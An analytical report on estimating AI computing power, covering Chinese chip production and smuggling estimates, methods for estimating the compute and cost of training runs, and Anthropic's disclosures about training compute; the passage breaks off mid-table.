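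The share has probably changed since. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company's 2026 compute spending would be $50 billion, about three times the 2025 total. Epoch AI calculates that if the top two developers quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, their combined share will double in two and a half years. But spending alone doesn't show that this is happening. Anthropic had about 7% of the compute running worldwide at the end of 2025. The rough figures above, with about 30 million H100e running worldwide, imply that its share in the third quarter of 2026 was 12% if it paid ordinary prices, and still about 7% if its short-term capacity was as expensive as Google's.

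## Estimating the chips in China, made there or smuggled in

The methods described so far work because companies publish some of the information analysts need, but sellers of AI chips in China often have good reason to publish nothing. Huawei is under US sanctions, and an accurate count of its chips would help American officials trace the foreign parts in them. Smugglers are breaking US export law. Analysts therefore rely on component stockpiles, court documents, reporters' interviews and officials' remarks, and their estimates vary far more than estimates for Nvidia or Google.

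### Huawei's output in 2025

Huawei's two main AI chips in 2025 were the Ascend 910B and the 910C, which combines two 910B dies in one package. In the SemiAnalysis report *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put the year's output at 805,000 chips. The research firm Bernstein estimated 700,000. Jeffrey Kessler, a senior official at the US Commerce Department, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei's "production capacity" for the year would be "at or below 200,000", as *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* reports.

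| Estimate for 2025 | 910B | 910C | Total chips | Processor dies | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46M | 560,000 |
| Epoch AI | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.40M | 530,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05M | 390,000 |
| US Commerce Department | not given | not given | up to 200,000 | up to 0.2–0.4M | up to 70,000–160,000 |

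Except for Epoch AI's own total, the last column counts a 910B as 0.34 H100e and a 910C as 0.78, roughly the middle of the published specifications. SemiAnalysis' total is 15% higher than Bernstein's in chips but 43% higher in computing power, because it includes many more 910Cs.

Most other estimates are near the top of the table. Mizuho Securities also expected 700,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). TrendForce (2025) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei would deliver more than 800,000. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes 800,000 as double the highest public estimate, which is hard to reconcile with these reports.

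Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department's figure covers only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain, and most Ascends were not. Huawei used shell companies to obtain dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls. In *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, the think tank CSIS reports that government officials told it Huawei had obtained more than 2 million of these dies. Patel and colleagues put the number above 2.9 million.

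A rough count of dies shows how much this definition could matter. By SemiAnalysis' figures, the Ascends shipped in 2024 and 2025 contain about 2 million dies. Industry sources told CSIS that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. If the same rate applied to the 910B, Huawei needed about 2.7 million dies. If TSMC supplied 2.9 million, Huawei could have made every chip without any Chinese dies. If TSMC supplied only 2 million, Huawei needed another 700,000 from SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, enough for about 260,000 finished 910Cs over the two years. Either way, the number of Ascends with Chinese dies could have been close to or below Kessler's figure.

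A strict definition would give an even lower number, because the memory was foreign too. Chips with both Chinese dies and Chinese HBM barely existed in 2025. If Kessler's figure has a consistent definition, it probably includes all chips with SMIC dies, wherever the memory was made.

Patel and colleagues would reject 200,000 even on that definition. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost 500,000 910Bs, but thought a memory shortage would stop Huawei from finishing them all. But that was a forecast of SMIC's output, and the yield may have been low. Mizuho estimated a yield of around 30% for the 910C.

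The Commerce Department's number was also loosely worded from the start. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Kessler's superior, had earlier put China's output of advanced chips, including those for smartphones, at 200,000, according to TrendForce. That figure can't include smartphone chips, since Huawei ships tens of millions of phones. Different definitions could therefore explain most of the gap between 200,000 and 800,000, but nobody has confirmed which definition the department used.

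The best estimate for chips delivered in 2025 seems to be about 800,000, although much of the support for it comes from SemiAnalysis alone. It gets some support from Huawei's statement in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" built from 910Cs, as reported in City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up*. If each has 384 chips, as Huawei's standard system does, that is at least 384,000 910Cs in one type of product. Some of them date from 2026, so the 2025 total remains uncertain.

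An estimate of the computing power in China should include Ascend chips with TSMC dies, because they work just as well as those with Chinese-made dies, but a forecast of what China can make after its foreign stockpiles run out should exclude them.

### Cambricon's published figures

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, made 127,673 chips in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to its annual report. Both figures count its data-centre chip, the Siyuan 590, together with small, cheap chips for other devices, so Epoch AI uses revenue to separate them.

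In 2024 Cambricon earned 6.54 million yuan from about 13,900 small chips, or 471 yuan each. At the same price, its 3.39 million yuan of small-chip revenue in 2025 would have come from about 7,200 chips. That leaves 110,000 Siyuan 590s. If the price had halved, the estimate of small chips would double and the estimate of 590s would fall by less than 7%, to 103,000.

The larger uncertainty is the chip's speed. Epoch AI counts each 590 as 0.26 H100e, based on a press report. At that rate, Cambricon's 2025 sales were about 29,000 H100e, roughly a twentieth of Huawei's. Bloomberg has reported a target of 500,000 units for 2026, up to 300,000 of them the 590 or its successor, the 690. Sales only tripled in 2025, so that target shouldn't go into a model as an estimate.

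### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It bases this on how many chips each source of memory could support, because it expects memory to run out before processor dies.

| Chip | Memory | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 340,000 |
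| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5M | 880,000 |

The 910C row shows how the method works. Chinese buyers accumulated about 13 million stacks of HBM before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of these, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei, and that production in late 2024 and 2025 used 7.6 million. Each 910C needs eight stacks, and 80% of the chips survive packaging, so the remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 chips. Some production in 2025 used smuggled HBM instead of the stockpile, which leaves enough stacks for another 150,000 chips.

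Epoch AI estimates the amount of smuggled memory from the published monthly sales of two Samsung memory distributors that allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. It treats revenue above their normal level as revenue from smuggled HBM and divides it by $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result highly speculative.

In September 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis predicted that, without smuggling, Huawei would instead make fewer Ascends in 2026, because Chinese HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's figure for chips with Chinese HBM, 240,000, is close to this. The forecasts differ mainly because Huawei designed the 950PR to work without HBM. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but thought it unsuitable for leading language models. A forecast based on a bottleneck can be wrong even when the estimate of the bottleneck is accurate, because the manufacturer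 may design a chip that avoids it.

Dies and chips are again easy to confuse. In 2025 Bloomberg reported a plan for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million is nearly twice as high in dies, because it counts packages with two dies each.

The 1.5 million figure may be too high. Half of it is a reported production target for the 950PR. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* gives the same target, but $12 billion for 1.5 million chips is only $8,000 each. Cambricon charged about $8,500 in 2025 for a chip with half the computing power of a 950. Either the revenue figure omits many chips, such as those Huawei uses itself, or Huawei expected to sell fewer than 1.5 million.

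The supply of Chinese HBM is also in doubt. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume, and that Huawei doesn't say who makes its own HBM. Removing those 240,000 chips would lower Huawei's total to 1.26 million chips, or about 760,000 H100e. Even with them, the total is less than 4% of the 23 million H100e that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026.

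### Legal sales by Nvidia

Nvidia's legal sales to China have depended on decisions by the US and Chinese governments. By April 2025, when the US stopped sales of the weakened H20 chip, China had imported almost $18 billion of them, equal to about 220,000 H100e. The US lifted the restriction in July, but China then limited imports. In January 2026, the US began to consider licences for the stronger H200 case by case. The conditions, listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, include a cap on sales to China at 50% of the number shipped to American customers.

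Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, but said on 17 November that it was no longer shipping them. It has also left them out of its revenue forecast (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*). At the $25,600 used earlier for an H100 or H200, $2.4 billion would buy about 94,000 chips. The true number is uncertain because the $2.4 billion may include other Hopper products.

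A legal sale doesn't guarantee that a chip has reached China. About 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, which carries a Reuters report. At the same price, they would be worth about $15 billion, more than six times the quarter's licensed sales. Unless the reported number is wrong, Nvidia must either have sold most of them earlier or still own them. Counting them as installed in mainland China would add 600,000 H100e, nearly as much as the central estimate of all smuggling through 2025.

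Estimates of chips in China leave out the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. In November, the US moved to limit exports to data centres that plan to offer Chinese companies such remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Smuggling, estimated from known cases

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number smuggled in two ways, once from the chips leaving supply chains and once from the chips reaching buyers. Nvidia's sales already include these chips, so smuggling changes where they are without adding to the world total.

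The diversion estimate starts with indictments and press investigations. The cases known by the end of 2025 involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of the cases account for almost 90% of the computing power.

The largest case is a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that they diverted $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100e, to a company that was sending them on to China. Prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million of that to China, though they allege that most of the servers went there. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of them did.

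The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 in its inspections. The difference of 50,000 GPUs would equal about 111,000 H100e, but no one has shown that they went to China. Epoch AI's estimate allows for anywhere from zero to 50,000 of them having gone there.

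A hand calculation shows how the known cases become a total. Taking 75% of the Supermicro figure, 50% of Megaspeed's and all of the rest gives about 191,000 H100e. Epoch AI also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate, which lowers this to 153,000. If investigators and reporters detect a quarter of all smuggling:

153,000 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000 H100e

Epoch AI's simulation gives a somewhat lower median of 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that range comes from uncertainty about the detection rate, which Epoch AI puts between 10% and 80%. In the hand calculation, a 10% detection rate gives 1.5 million and an 80% rate gives 190,000.

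There is little direct evidence for the 25% detection rate. Epoch AI bases it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that smuggling through companies is more like these crimes than like the drug trade, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. But a single detection rate may not suit a total that depends on two very large cases. If large schemes are easier to find than small ones, multiplying the Supermicro case by four will give too high a total. On the other hand, one undiscovered scheme of the same size would add more than 100,000 H100e.

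### Smuggling, estimated from sellers in China

Selling banned chips is legal within China, so vendors can advertise and reporters can find them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Sales per vendor are much harder to estimate. One vendor told the *Times* that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described an order of 2,000.

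Epoch AI follows an earlier study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each one sells. For 2024, the 90% range for vendors is 38 to 150, and the 95% range for chips per vendor is 204 to 12,000. The central values, taken as geometric means, are about 75 vendors and 1,560 chips:

75 × 1,560 ≈ 117,000 chips

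This estimate would be too low if some vendors sell far more chips than others. A few large vendors would raise the average to about 2,700 chips, and 75 vendors would then sell about 200,000 in total.

The width of the range depends on a similar choice, whether vendors' sales vary together or independently. Using one random sales figure for all vendors in each run of the simulation makes the range very wide, because their sales are all high or all low. Using a separate figure for each vendor makes the range too narrow, because high and low sales cancel out. Epoch AI uses a compromise in which market conditions affect all vendors together and each vendor's sales also vary separately.

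Epoch AI then assumes that 82% of smuggled chips pass through these vendors, with a range of 57% to 96%, and scales the total up to cover the rest. It also allows for much larger vendors during the H20 ban from April to July 2025, when the *Financial Times* reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips. It estimates a total of 700,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 combined, with a 90% range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

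### How other estimates compare

CNAS estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, later used that estimate as the starting point for one covering 2025. Epoch AI lists both estimates alongside its own combined figures.

| Period | Measure | CNAS or ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Chips | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
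| 2024 | H100e | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | Chips | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025 | H100e | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29M) |
| Both years | H100e | 452,000 (194,000–1.3M) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59M) |

Epoch AI's estimates of chip counts are 24–30% higher than the others, but its estimates of total computing power are about 54% higher in each year because it assumes a larger share of H100s and H200s in 2024 and of Blackwells in 2025. The Supermicro indictment and the *Financial Times* both describe B200s, which are Blackwell chips, reaching China, so the larger Blackwell share seems reasonable for 2025.

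The three estimates agree within a factor of 1.5, but this is weaker evidence than agreement among independent studies would be, because Zakaria built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI took half of its method from the CNAS study. An error in the number of chips per vendor would affect all three estimates.

### Combining the two sides

Epoch AI's published total of 660,000 H100e comes from a simulation. Each run draws one value from the diversion estimate and one from the resale estimate, then takes their weighted average, with more weight on diversion.

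Averaging the draws pushes the median up. The combined figure is 660,000, although the greater weight on diversion would suggest one closer to 530,000 than to 700,000. Both distributions have long upper tails, and a high draw raises an ordinary average more than a low draw reduces it. For example, the average of 200,000 and 2 million is 1.1 million, while their geometric mean is 632,000. Epoch AI acknowledges that averaging has this effect and also narrows the range.

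For estimates with errors that multiply, it is more natural to combine logarithms and give more weight to the more precise estimate. A 90% range covers 3.29 standard deviations of a normal distribution, so each side's standard deviation on the log scale is:

*s* = ln(top of range ÷ bottom of range) ÷ 3.29

That gives 0.66 for diversion and 0.70 for resale. If the errors are independent, the best weights are proportional to 1/*s*², or 53% for diversion and 47% for resale:

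0.53 × ln 530,000 + 0.47 × ln 700,000 ≈ ln 605,000

The combined standard deviation is 1 ÷ √(1/0.66² + 1/0.70²), or about 0.48. This corresponds to a factor of 2.2 in either direction, giving a range of 275,000 to 1.3 million.

However, it is doubtful that the two estimates are independent. The five cases that appear in both of Epoch AI's lists account for only about 3% of the diverted computing power, but the larger cases may overlap too. The *Financial Times* repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers in its reporting on Chinese resellers, and some of those servers may be the ones in the indictment. Both estimates also use similar assumptions to convert chips into H100e. If Blackwells made up 30% of the chips smuggled in 2025 rather than half, both estimates for that year would fall by about a sixth.

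If the two estimates share errors, the second adds less information, so there is less reason to narrow the range. With the same weights and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the range widens to about 230,000 to 1.6 million.

A more cautious approach assumes that either estimate could be right. It takes half of the simulated values from the diversion method and half from the resale method, without averaging them, to allow for the chance that one method is badly wrong and nobody knows which. The resulting 90% range is about 190,000 to 1.9 million.

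| Method | Median H100e | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion alone | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6M |
| Resale alone | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3M |
| Averaged draws, as published | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6M |
| Weighted by precision, independent errors | 605,000 | 275,000–1.3M |
| Same weights, correlation of 0.5 | 605,000 | 230,000–1.6M |
| Either side may be right | 605,000 | 190,000–1.9M |

The choice barely affects the median but changes the range a lot. The medians differ by only a factor of 1.3, but with errors this large, two independent estimates would typically differ by a factor of 2 or more. The closeness could easily be luck or the result of shared sources, so it is no reason to prefer a narrow range. The evidence seems to support an estimate of about 600,000, with a range of 200,000 to 1.8 million.

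The lower end is open to dispute. Epoch AI says the true total is almost certainly above 300,000, but its 90% range starts at 290,000, which leaves about a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000. The known cases alone don't establish such a high minimum, since they come to about 153,000 in the hand calculation above, after allowing for false reports and chips that never arrived.

Epoch AI's comparisons imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100e through legal imports and domestic production by the end of 2025. Smuggled chips would then make up about a third of the country's total at the published median, but anywhere from 14% to 61% across the range that allows for either side being right.

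### Mismatched trade records

Analysts can also look for smuggling in trade records, without relying on indictments or vendors. The exporting and importing countries each record a shipment, so a large difference between their records may point to hidden trade. Suppose China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $45,000 per GPU, including its share of the rest of the server, the $3.2 billion difference would pay for about 70,000 Blackwell chips, or 180,000 H100e.

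That conversion assumes the whole gap is smuggled AI servers, but there are several innocent explanations. The most important is that customs offices often record imports by the country where the goods were made, but exports by the last destination known when the goods leave. If a company assembles a server in Malaysia and sells it to a dealer in Singapore or Hong Kong, who later resells it in China, China may record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia records an export to Singapore or Hong Kong. The two countries' totals can therefore differ by billions of dollars even if nobody hides anything.

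The two countries may also classify the same equipment differently, for instance as servers in one and computer parts in the other. Export statistics can omit goods that pass through free-trade zones. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and a shipment sent in December may arrive in January, but these last two differences are too small to explain a sixfold gap. The totals also include servers without restricted chips, which are legal to sell.

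An analyst can test some of these explanations. If goods are passing through Singapore or Hong Kong, Malaysia's recorded exports to those places should be large enough to cover the gap. A similar gap before the US restricted chip sales in 2022, or for products that nobody needs to smuggle, would suggest ordinary differences in record-keeping. Value per kilogram helps distinguish AI servers from ordinary ones, which cost far less for their weight.

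Records of individual shipments are better evidence because they can identify the product and the companies, but they cover much less of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, roughly 0.5% of the amount in the Supermicro indictment. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly, so a smuggler could avoid its count by describing a server in general terms. The shipments it found are useful evidence of routes. A large gap between two countries' totals would be a reason to investigate further. Neither is a sound basis for changing the estimate of about 600,000 H100e.

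## Estimating the compute and cost of one training run

The size of a developer's chip fleet limits how much compute it could have used to train any one model, but many training runs use far less. To estimate a single run's compute, an analyst needs evidence about the run itself, such as the model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, or how many chips the run used and for how long.

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how Epoch fills in the training compute of each model in its database. Epoch uses the developer's figure if there is one. Otherwise it prefers to count the operations implied by the model's size and training data, and uses chip time when it can't. If the developer has published almost nothing, Epoch may infer the compute from the model's scores on benchmarks (standard tests).

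### Counting operations and chip time

A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much again, which brings the total to 6:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

If the developer trains on the same text twice, its tokens count twice. The word "active" matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a small part of the network. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. Using the larger number in the formula would overstate its training compute 18-fold.

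The chip-time method multiplies the number of chips by the training time in seconds, each chip's rated speed and the utilisation, as in the earlier calculation for 10,000 H100s. Epoch AI considers this method less reliable because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation, which is typically 30–50% for large runs. They also need to know the number format, because the rated speed depends on it. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit speed, but developers have done much of their training in 16-bit numbers, at which an H100 is rated at only 989 trillion operations per second.

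DeepSeek-V3 is old by now, but DeepSeek published enough about it to compare the methods. According to its technical report, pretraining (the main phase, in which the model learns to predict text) used 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with the same arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. A later DeepSeek paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), gives the computation per token and the utilisation.

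| Method | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own count | 250 billion FLOP per token × 14.8 trillion tokens | 3.7×10²⁴ |
| Parameters and tokens | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3×10²⁴ |
| Chip time, reported utilisation | 2.664 million hours × 989 trillion FLOP/s × 38.9% | 3.7×10²⁴ |
| Chip time, typical utilisation | The same, at 30–50% | 2.8–4.7×10²⁴ |

The formula based on parameters gives an estimate 11% too low because it omits attention, the step that compares each token with earlier ones. The compute attention needs depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. For V3, which did most of its pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens, attention adds about 30 billion FLOP per token, enough to explain the gap. The formula would miss more compute for a model trained on much longer passages.

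The figures in the first and third rows aren't independent, because DeepSeek had to count the operations to calculate its utilisation, so their match is less impressive than it looks. The last row is a fairer test of what an outsider could estimate, and both ends of its range are within 30% of DeepSeek's count.

An outsider could still have overestimated V3's compute by a factor of two because of its number format. V3 did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, but DeepSeek's chips achieved only about 19% of their rated 8-bit speed. The natural estimate, using the 8-bit rating and assuming 40% utilisation, would have been 7.6×10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI doesn't adjust its FLOP totals for precision, so two models with the same total may have needed quite different amounts of chip time.

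Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how much it had to assume. Each grade corresponds to a 90% range.

| Grade | Range either way | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | A reported figure, or known chips and time with an assumed utilisation |
| Likely | A factor of 10 | An important detail is missing, such as the number format |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | Chips and training time are themselves credible guesses |

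Epoch AI gives MedBERT, a small medical language model, as an example of a "Likely" entry. Its developers said they used one chip for a week but didn't state the precision, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. GPT-4 is "Speculative" because the details of its chips and training time come from secondhand reports. The grade reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute figure can be more certain than its grade implies. Still, a speculative estimate of 10²⁶ FLOP has a range of about 3×10²⁴ to 3×10²⁷, which is too wide to determine whether the model crossed any of the legal thresholds described earlier.

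### What a quoted training cost leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour for 2.788 million chip-hours. Those hours include extending the model to longer texts and a short final phase. DeepSeek states in its report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many people took it as the cost of developing the model.

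| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The final run | $5.6M | 2.788 million hours at $2 |
| Buying the 2,048 chips it used | about $52M | $25,600 each, the price used earlier for an H100 or H200 |
| Buying DeepSeek's reported fleet | about $1B | 50,000 chips of the Hopper generation |
| Renting that fleet for a year | about $880M | $2 an hour |

These rows overlap, so they shouldn't be added up. The run used 2,048 chips for about 57 days. If the chips last four years, that is 4% of their life, or about $2 million of the purchase price. The rest of the $5.6 million would cover servers, networking, electricity and the chip owner's profit. The rental figure is a fair price for the run alone, while the purchase price is closer to what a company must spend before it can start.

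The cost of experiments is harder to estimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* cites press reports that DeepSeek has 50,000 chips, which DeepSeek hasn't confirmed. If the reports are right, the final run used only 0.6% of the chip-hours those chips could provide in a year. DeepSeek used the rest for experiments, other models and serving users, or left it idle, and nobody outside the company knows the proportions. Failed runs can also add to the cost, although DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier version of V3 and repeat part of the training.

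Staff can cost almost as much as everything else combined. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that research staff made up 29–49% of the development cost of GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and a few other models, while energy made up only 2–6%. Their estimates included experiments and spread the price of the chips over their useful life. An analyst comparing two quoted costs should check that both cover the same things, because a company can quote the final run to look efficient or the whole programme to impress investors.

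### Reinforcement learning and reused base models

After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Generating an attempt takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes another 6:

RL compute = active parameters × (2 × tokens generated + 6 × tokens trained on)

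If DeepSeek generated a trillion tokens with V3 and trained on all of them, RL would add 3×10²³ FLOP, or about 8% of the pretraining total. Estimating RL compute from chip time and a pretraining utilisation figure would overstate the FLOP, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on V3. In a 2025 paper in *Nature*, it reported that the additional training took 147,000 H800 hours and cost $294,000. That figure excludes the training of V3, which accounts for 95% of the total chip time behind R1. RL soon took a much larger share of training compute elsewhere. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart with about as much compute for RL as for pretraining, so an estimate based only on pretraining tokens would have missed about half of the total.

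Epoch AI includes the base model's compute in a model's training compute. This is appropriate for estimating what it took to make one model, but adding up a developer's models this way counts a shared base more than once. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, and R1 took 2.935 million including V3, its base. The two figures add up to 5.7 million chip-hours, almost twice what DeepSeek used for both models.

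The same problem may affect Anthropic's models. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the pretraining loss of successive Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and RL doesn't affect it because RL comes after pretraining. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss. One would expect this if all three came from one base model, although similar losses don't prove it. If they did share a base model, an analyst who counted a separate pretraining run for each would have tripled the true pretraining compute.

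### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

For a closed model, benchmark scores may be the only evidence available. Epoch AI uses models with known training compute to fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark. It then uses each curve to estimate the compute that matches the closed model's score, and combines the estimates from many benchmarks. To check the fit, it hides some scores and sees whether the estimates remain reasonable. It may also adjust the combined estimate for what it knows about the developer's chips.

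The main weakness is that newer models get better scores from the same compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the improvement in algorithms at about sixfold a year. If efficiency grows by a factor of *g* each year and the comparison models are *t* years older, then:

overstatement = *g*ᵗ

Suppose a new model matches the scores of a year-old model that took 3×10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given score falls sixfold a year, the new model needed only about 5×10²⁵ FLOP, and assuming it took as much as the old one would overestimate its compute by a factor of 6. The error would be a factor of 2.4 for a six-month gap and almost 15 for an 18-month gap. The rate of decline is uncertain, and at threefold a year the error for a one-year gap would be a factor of 3.

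DeepSeek-V3 is a rough test case. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, judged that it performed close to American models 7–10 months older. He also said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, according to The Decoder, rather than the billions in some rumours. If that means $20–50 million, and Anthropic paid $2 an hour for H100s running at 40% of their 16-bit speed, the run took between 1.4×10²⁵ and 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. That is 4 to 10 times V3's total, so an analyst who assumed the two models used equal compute would have overestimated V3's by that factor. Growth of sixfold a year explains a factor of 2.8 to 4.5 over 7–10 months. The rest could come from a higher price for Anthropic's chips, a real gap in performance, or DeepSeek being unusually efficient.

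Reinforcement learning is a separate source of error because it can raise scores a lot without a larger pretraining run. IT之家 reports figures from Kaplan's post, including scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
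| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The losses suggest that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a larger or better pretraining run than o3, although an analyst using scores alone would estimate much more compute for o3. Some of o3's advantage came from additional compute, since RL uses chips too, but an analyst can't tell how much from a curve fitted to models with little RL. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that the AECI tests used different settings for different models, so small gaps mean little.

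Loss is hard to convert into compute. RL doesn't affect it, but better algorithms lower it too, and the two companies measure it on different texts. According to Radar Digital, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't show that compute jumped equally suddenly.

Epoch AI reduces the bias by comparing a model only with others of similar efficiency. It compared the leading models of 2024 with models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. This works only if developers of recent models disclose their compute, which the leading companies seldom do.

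An analyst could instead divide by an assumed efficiency gain, but gains measured on small models may not apply to large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 at 10²⁵ FLOP. If real algorithms behave this way, a correction based on small experiments would be too small for a frontier model.

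### Anthropic's corrections

Anthropic has twice corrected beliefs about whether its models reached 10²⁶ FLOP. In February 2025 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, described Claude 3.7 Sonnet as one of the first of a new generation of models trained with at least that much compute. He then added a correction, reproduced in Willison (2025), saying Anthropic had told him that it wouldn't count the model as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and that future models would be much bigger. At the prices used above, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $140 million, so Mollick's figure was probably three to seven times too high.

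Many people therefore expected the models of 2026 to be trained with far more than 10²⁶ FLOPs. In his December post, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than that, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish made the same point that day and, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, attributed much of the recent gain in ability to better algorithms rather than more compute.

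*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) relays McCandlish's clarification that the bound includes RL, so an analyst can't reconcile a higher estimate with the disclosure by assuming that Anthropic left out the later stages of training. It also quotes Kaplan's statement that many of the models used "considerably less". But the bound applies only to "most" models, and the strongest models are the most likely exceptions. An analyst would therefore misread the disclosure by entering 10²⁶ as the upper limit for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model.

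Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of training compute, revised his estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models in reply to backslashN. He had first guessed that they took 3×10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table shows both guesses, with the token counts and FLOP calculated from his other numbers.

| | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
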